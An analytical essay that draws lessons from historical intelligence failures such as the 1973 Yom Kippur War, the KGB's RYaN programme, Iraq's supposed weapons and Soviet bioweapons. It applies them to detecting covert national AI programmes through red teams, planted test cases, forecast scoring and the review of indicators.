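Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. The Israeli inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), found that military intelligence had received many warnings in the days before and knew that forces of unprecedented size faced Israel on both fronts. An Israeli assessment of 2 October opened with a report that Syria was about to attack the Golan Heights. Its writers discounted the report because they thought Syria was too weak in the air to succeed alone, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission*. A translation of the inquiry's report, *Israel* (1974), records that nobody disagreed when the head of research called war unlikely at the prime minister's political and military consultation on 3 October. The prime minister put the subject on the Cabinet's agenda for 7 October, which turned out to be the day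 after the attack.

The analysts believed that Syria was preparing to defend itself and that Egypt was holding an exercise. They assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it could bomb Israel's airfields, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Israelis called these assumptions "the conception". Anyone who accepts both can explain away a military buildup of any size. Egypt had also massed troops in 1971, 1972 and May 1973 without attacking. Eliyahu Zeira, the director of military intelligence, testified that an officer who sees this for the fourth time takes it as "data of a drill", according to The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*.

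The three earlier drills were weaker evidence against war than Zeira thought, and his analysts were still reporting a "low probability" the day before it began. Under a rough rule devised by the mathematician Laplace, the probability of an event is the number of times it has happened plus one, divided by the number of times it could have happened plus two. With no wars after three build-ups, the probability of war after the fourth is 1 in 5, or 20 percent. If forces of unprecedented size were three times as likely before a war as before a drill, the probability rises to 43 percent.

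The size of the deployment could have exposed the mistake. According to a CIA (1973) memorandum written later that month, American analysts had seen Egypt's activities as "carbon copies" of earlier ones, and the agency's review would have to find the differences. Someone could have looked for them in September by comparing the number and position of the troops with those in the three drills.

American analysts had some very good information. The CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013) describes a report of 29 September on a Syrian plan to attack with at least four divisions along an 80-kilometre front. Brigade commanders already had their orders. But the Americans expected Israel to recognise any threat to itself. Shryock (1977), writing from memory in *The Intelligence Community Post-Mortem Program, 1973-1975*, says that Israel's failure to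 expect an attack strengthened the Americans' own belief that none was coming. The two services' agreement was therefore little more reliable than one service's opinion. Dissent could also bring punishment. An Israeli intelligence officer was reprimanded for warning that Syria would attack, according to Keinon, in *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning*.

Zeira had also promised the army that he could always give enough warning to call up the reserves, so its commanders made no detailed plan for holding both fronts without them. He gave his warning at about 4.30 on the morning of the attack, and his predicted start time was four hours too late. The Agranat Commission thought the chief of staff should have recommended a partial call-up at the beginning of that week, and a large one by 5 October even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear. The threshold rule supports this,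 because a partial call-up does little harm compared with an invasion.

### RYaN and its list

The Soviet Union had itself suffered a surprise attack, the German invasion of 1941. Its programme for detecting another, RYaN, took its name from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, dates the KGB's joint work on RYaN with East German intelligence to 1981–1989.

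The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) lists signs that the KGB hoped would reveal a decision to strike, including a crowded White House car park, officials who work late or leave dinners early, and former presidents arriving in Washington. The catalogue almost never mentions innocent explanations, though a budget dispute would also fill the car park. One entry excludes unusual staff work during large exercises, while another treats exercises as a pretext for keeping troops ready. An officer could therefore count the same exercise as harmless or suspicious.

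By 1986 the KGB's list had 292 indicators, according to the historian Simon Miles in *The War Scare That Wasn't*. If each had a 2 percent chance of appearing in an ordinary month, the KGB would have seen about six a month on average, even with no attack in preparation. It could have discovered that such signs also appeared in quiet months by counting parked cars, one of the indicators, during those months.

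The KGB's experts partly understood the problem. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records that a visiting KGB general, Shapkin, warned against being deceived by a large number of indicators and wanted to keep only those that were "indispensable" for an attack. But an indispensable event can still be a poor indicator if it also happens when no attack is planned. For example, a president would presumably consult his advisers before a nuclear strike, but he also consults them most weeks.

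The KGB set aside 300 posts for RYaN and required monthly reports from selected officers abroad. Even without a quota of alarms, an officer who has to report on nuclear attack every month will be tempted to find something. Meanwhile, a computer model weighed 40,000 factors and calculated that Soviet power had fallen to 45 percent of America's by 1984, according to *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015). That figure describes the balance of power and is not evidence that the stronger side meant to attack.

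### How dangerous was Able Archer 83?

In November 1983 NATO staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders thought the exercise was cover for a real attack. They have also disagreed about its dates. Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) corrects an account that dated it from 2 to 11 November, and Miles gives 7 to 11 November.

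Jones and colleagues argue that the danger was real. They rely mainly on a 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which drew on hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews. According to the board, the Soviet Union made more than 36 intelligence flights, suspended all other flights from 4 to 10 November, and moved nuclear weapons by helicopter to the units that would fire them. The board concluded that the United States might have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger".

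Miles replies that the supposed link between RYaN and the exercise comes from one man. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, told versions of the story in four books, and later authors repeated it. None of the documents he smuggled out shows the link. Soviet leaders' memoirs don't mention the exercise, and East German and Czechoslovak files show that RYaN was still a research project in 1983. NATO held similar exercises every year, and Warsaw Pact observers had watched the 1980 and 1981 exercises calmly.

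Miles is convincing about RYaN, because Soviet leaders would hardly have started a nuclear war on the advice of an unfinished system. His argument is weaker on the military alert, since some of the evidence for Soviet anxiety came from intercepted communications, not from Gordievsky. Soviet generals may have taken precautions without their political leaders considering a first strike. The KGB's archives remain largely closed, and the board admitted that it was hard to tell how worried the Soviets were.

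The Soviet alert could have grown worse if the Americans had matched it. Leonard Perroots, the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe, saw the Soviet activity and chose not to raise American readiness. The KGB's 1984 catalogue lists higher readiness of American nuclear forces in Europe as a sign of attack, so raising it would have given Moscow the evidence it was looking for.

### Iraq before 2003

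In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes that might be used in uranium centrifuges. Satellites had photographed tanker trucks at suspected chemical weapons sites. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball had supplied nearly 100 reports about mobile laboratories for germ weapons. All this was more persuasive because Iraq had concealed a biological weapons programme from UN inspectors until 1995.

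A presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons. Analysts had assumed that Iraq was still hiding weapons, so they took the lack of evidence as a sign that it was hiding them well. A search that found nothing should have lowered their suspicion, at least slightly.

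Each of the main indicators had evidence against it. The Energy Department's centrifuge specialists thought the tubes were more likely to be for rockets, and the dimensions matched a rocket Iraq already made. Truck activity seemed to increase partly because satellites were photographing the sites more often. A wall blocked the route that Curveball's laboratories supposedly took in and out of one building, but analysts attributed the wall to Iraqi deception.

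Curveball's reports also show how repetition can inflate an estimate. An analyst who gave each of 100 reports a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, and multiplied the ratios as if the reports were independent, would get a combined ratio of about 83 million in favor of a story that Curveball admitted in 2011 he had made up.

The Iraq Survey Group, which searched Iraq after the invasion, concluded in 2004 that Saddam Hussein had wanted Iran to think he might still have such weapons. This was a cause of Iraq's obstruction, and analysts might have listed it as a rival explanation.

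### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention that bans biological weapons, then expanded its secret work on them. Much of that work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially developed vaccines and medicines. Biopreparat did some real medical work, so its cover story was partly true.

The clearest indicator came from the city of Sverdlovsk, where anthrax killed at least 66 people in 1979. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory, while the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The American biologist Matthew Meselson found the meat explanation plausible in the 1980s. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he and his colleagues went to Sverdlovsk and mapped where the victims had been. They reported in *Science* in 1994 that most had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory, and that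 livestock had died further along the same line. Contaminated meat would not explain why the deaths followed the wind direction. This pattern could have exposed the lie in 1979, but outsiders couldn't get the victims' addresses.

Western governments suspected Soviet military laboratories, but they underestimated the civilian part of the programme until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. They might have become suspicious earlier if they could have compared the institutes' staff and equipment with their output of medicines. The Soviets misjudged the Americans too. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed that the United States really gave up its germ weapons in 1969.

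### Which of these errors are likely with AI

A fixed assumption is hardest to correct when the evidence is ambiguous, as most evidence about AI projects is. The same data centres fit both "Beijing only wants economic growth" and "Beijing is racing for AGI", so either could become such an assumption. AI tools may add to the danger. In *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, Graves (2026) warns that a tool may select and rank reports before an analyst sees any of them. If several agencies used the same model, they could all miss the same evidence. Israel had a similar weakness in 1973, when only one body evaluated intelligence for the whole government.

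Reports about AI are also more likely to repeat a single source, at least in public debate. Epoch AI produces so many of the estimates of chips and data centres that a newsletter, a think-tank paper and a newspaper may all rely on the same calculation. Analysts should trace every figure to whoever first produced it, and count it once. They should also check whether an apparent surge in Chinese construction is real or only the result of more satellite photographs.

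Monitoring an AI project is especially likely to make it look guilty. Chip smuggling and heavily guarded data centres can look like signs of a secret programme when they are only reactions to export controls and threats of sabotage.

Mirror-imaging means assuming that other people think as you do. It is fairly safe when predicting the technical steps of an AI project, because engineers everywhere train large models in similar ways, but much riskier when judging the project's purpose. In 1973, American analysts thought no rational leader would start a war he expected to lose, but Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, could hope to gain politically from a military defeat. According to Shryock, analysts may have made the same mistake the next year, when Greece's military ruler backed a coup in Cyprus despite the risk of war with Turkey. An American who spends every day among people trying to build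 AGI could easily assume that China's leaders want it as badly.

Reporting quotas probably matter less for AI, because software can count cooling units every month and career incentives don't affect its counts. But companies that sell warnings still have an incentive to find threats, as do developers that publish regular threat reports.

The Soviet method of hiding weapons work inside civilian institutes suits AI very well, because a secret project can use the same chips that serve customers. But the comparison that might have exposed Biopreparat is easier to make for AI, because a large training run uses computing power that customers would otherwise pay for.

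Watchers can also relax after a good report. Shryock describes an American estimate that India could test a nuclear device at almost any time. After the agencies published it, reporting on the subject almost stopped, and India's test in May 1974 surprised them. The same could happen after an agency publishes its first big assessment of a rival's AI programme.

### Old cases with the outcome hidden

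Testing the indicators on past cases takes little effort and can reveal these errors before they have consequences. An organiser from outside the team collects files on past suspects, removes everything dated after a chosen day, and changes the names. The analysts apply their list of indicators and write down a probability for each file. The organiser reveals what happened only after they have finished.

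The files must include suspects who turned out to be innocent and cases where warning worked, because indicators drawn only from failures will include many events that usually lead to nothing. The office that Shryock describes produced seven post-mortems between 1973 and 1975, and only one paper about a success.

Disguising the cases takes care, because any experienced analyst will recognise the Yom Kippur War, and a language model trained on histories of it will do so even more reliably. The organiser can use obscure cases, move the events to an invented country, or commission new cases from people who have run such programmes.

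A small test gives only a rough estimate of a system's accuracy. If a system detects 8 of 10 guilty cases, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 97 percent. Showing that false alarms are rare takes even more cases. To be 95 percent confident that the false-alarm rate is below 5 percent, the team needs 59 innocent cases without a single false alarm. For a rate below 1 percent, it needs 299. There aren't that many historical cases, but a government could run the same indicators on 299 commercial data centres in its own country, after checking what each one is for.

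### A second team and planted cases

After the 1973 war, the American review proposed finding a systematic way to present the views of devil's advocates, and Israeli military intelligence set up a unit to argue against its own assessments. A system that looks for secret racing should have a second team that argues for whichever explanation the first team has rejected. Usually this will be the innocent explanation. In the KGB's case, a second team would have asked how many cars are normally parked outside the White House. In 1973, however, the innocent explanation was wrong, and a second team would have needed to argue against it.

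Objecting as a formality achieves little. The second team needs the original reports, not the first team's summary, and it should have to name something that would happen if it were right. In September 1973, it could have said that the troops would go home after a drill but stay at the front if war was planned. It also needs its own route to the decision-maker, so that its members aren't treated like the officer who warned about Syria.

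Planted cases test whether a warning system detects the activity it was designed to detect. A few trusted officials invent a covert project and insert traces of it into the incoming data, such as a false shipping record, a job advertisement and an altered satellite image. They also plant innocent cases to check whether the analysts raise false alarms. If the analysts find 28 of 40 planted projects, the measured detection rate is 70 percent, with a plausible range of about 53 to 83 percent. The rate against a real adversary will probably be lower, because a state has more time and money for concealment than the testers do.

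Testers must be able to stop an exercise before anyone mistakes it for a real warning and acts on it. In November 1979 a training scenario got into the live computers at the American air defence headquarters and showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the radars and satellites, which showed no sign of one. For an AI warning system, the testers should give a sealed list of the planted cases to an official who sees every alarm before it reaches a minister and can stop any that a planted case set off.

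### Scoring the probabilities

The Brier score, on which lower is better, can reveal overconfident analysts, but it is less helpful when the feared event is rare. Suppose three forecasters each assess 100 actors, one of which has a covert project.

| Forecaster | Probabilities given | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Never singles anyone out | 1 percent for everyone | 0.0099 |
| Finds a useful shortlist | 15 percent for six actors, including the guilty one, and 0.1 percent for the rest | 0.0084 |
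| Suspects the wrong actors | 15 percent for six innocent actors, and 0.1 percent for the rest | 0.0113 |

All three scores look much better than the 0.081 that superforecasters achieved on public questions, but only one of the three forecasters would help anyone find the project. That forecaster's score is just 16 percent better than the score of the forecaster who treats everyone alike. Evaluators should therefore compare a warning system's score with what the base rate alone would achieve, and report missed warnings and false alarms separately.

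The evidence from studies of real intelligence forecasts is encouraging but limited. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts were good at separating events that happened from events that did not, and senior analysts did better than junior ones. The analysts' main fault was that they expressed more doubt than their record justified. Mandel and Barnes corrected much of this afterwards by moving the probabilities closer to 0 or 100 percent.

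Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner (2018) compared intelligence reports with a prediction market in which American intelligence staff bet on future events, and found the market more accurate. Mandel replied that it was too soon to tell. The comparison is difficult partly because the reports often gave no numbers, so readers had to estimate the probabilities the writers had in mind.

Neither result shows that analysts can detect a rare hidden plan. An analyst who predicted "no war this week" every week from the start of 1971 until Egypt and Syria attacked would have been right about 143 times out of 144. Most questions in intelligence reports also concern things nobody is trying hard to hide, such as whether a government will survive an election. When a plan is hidden, the adversary is working to make the forecast wrong. One false assumption can also spoil every forecast on a subject, so a long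 record of success on other subjects gives little protection.

The correction for underconfidence could be harmful here. Suppose a government had decided to act if the estimated probability of a covert project reached 10 percent, and the correction lowered the estimate from 12 percent to 6. The estimate would no longer trigger action, even though the correction improved the average score.

Many hidden plans also have no known outcome to score. If scorers record every undiscovered project as "no project", they will reward analysts who never suspect anyone. Scorers can instead use questions with clear answers, such as whether a site will draw more than 100 megawatts by June or whether a state will admit inspectors. Success on those questions is good evidence that analysts understand activity, but weaker evidence that they understand intent.

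### Retiring indicators

The tests also produce a record for each indicator. Suppose the lights are on late at a ministry in 12 of 40 weeks before a crisis, and in 30 of 100 ordinary weeks. Both rates are 30 percent, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and the indicator adds work without helping to predict a crisis. If the ratio stays close to 1 as new cases are added, the team should remove the indicator from the alarm list and record the date and the reason.

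An indicator that has never appeared can still be good evidence if it does appear. Analysts may never see an order to falsify computing records, for example, but the team should keep that indicator and use planted cases to test whether analysts would notice it.

Indicators can also stop working. Turning away customers might distinguish secret data centres from ordinary ones this year but become useless once large AI developers routinely rent whole campuses. The team should recalculate the ratios at least once a year, and immediately after a change in the technology or the market. Someone other than the person who proposed an indicator should decide whether to retire it.
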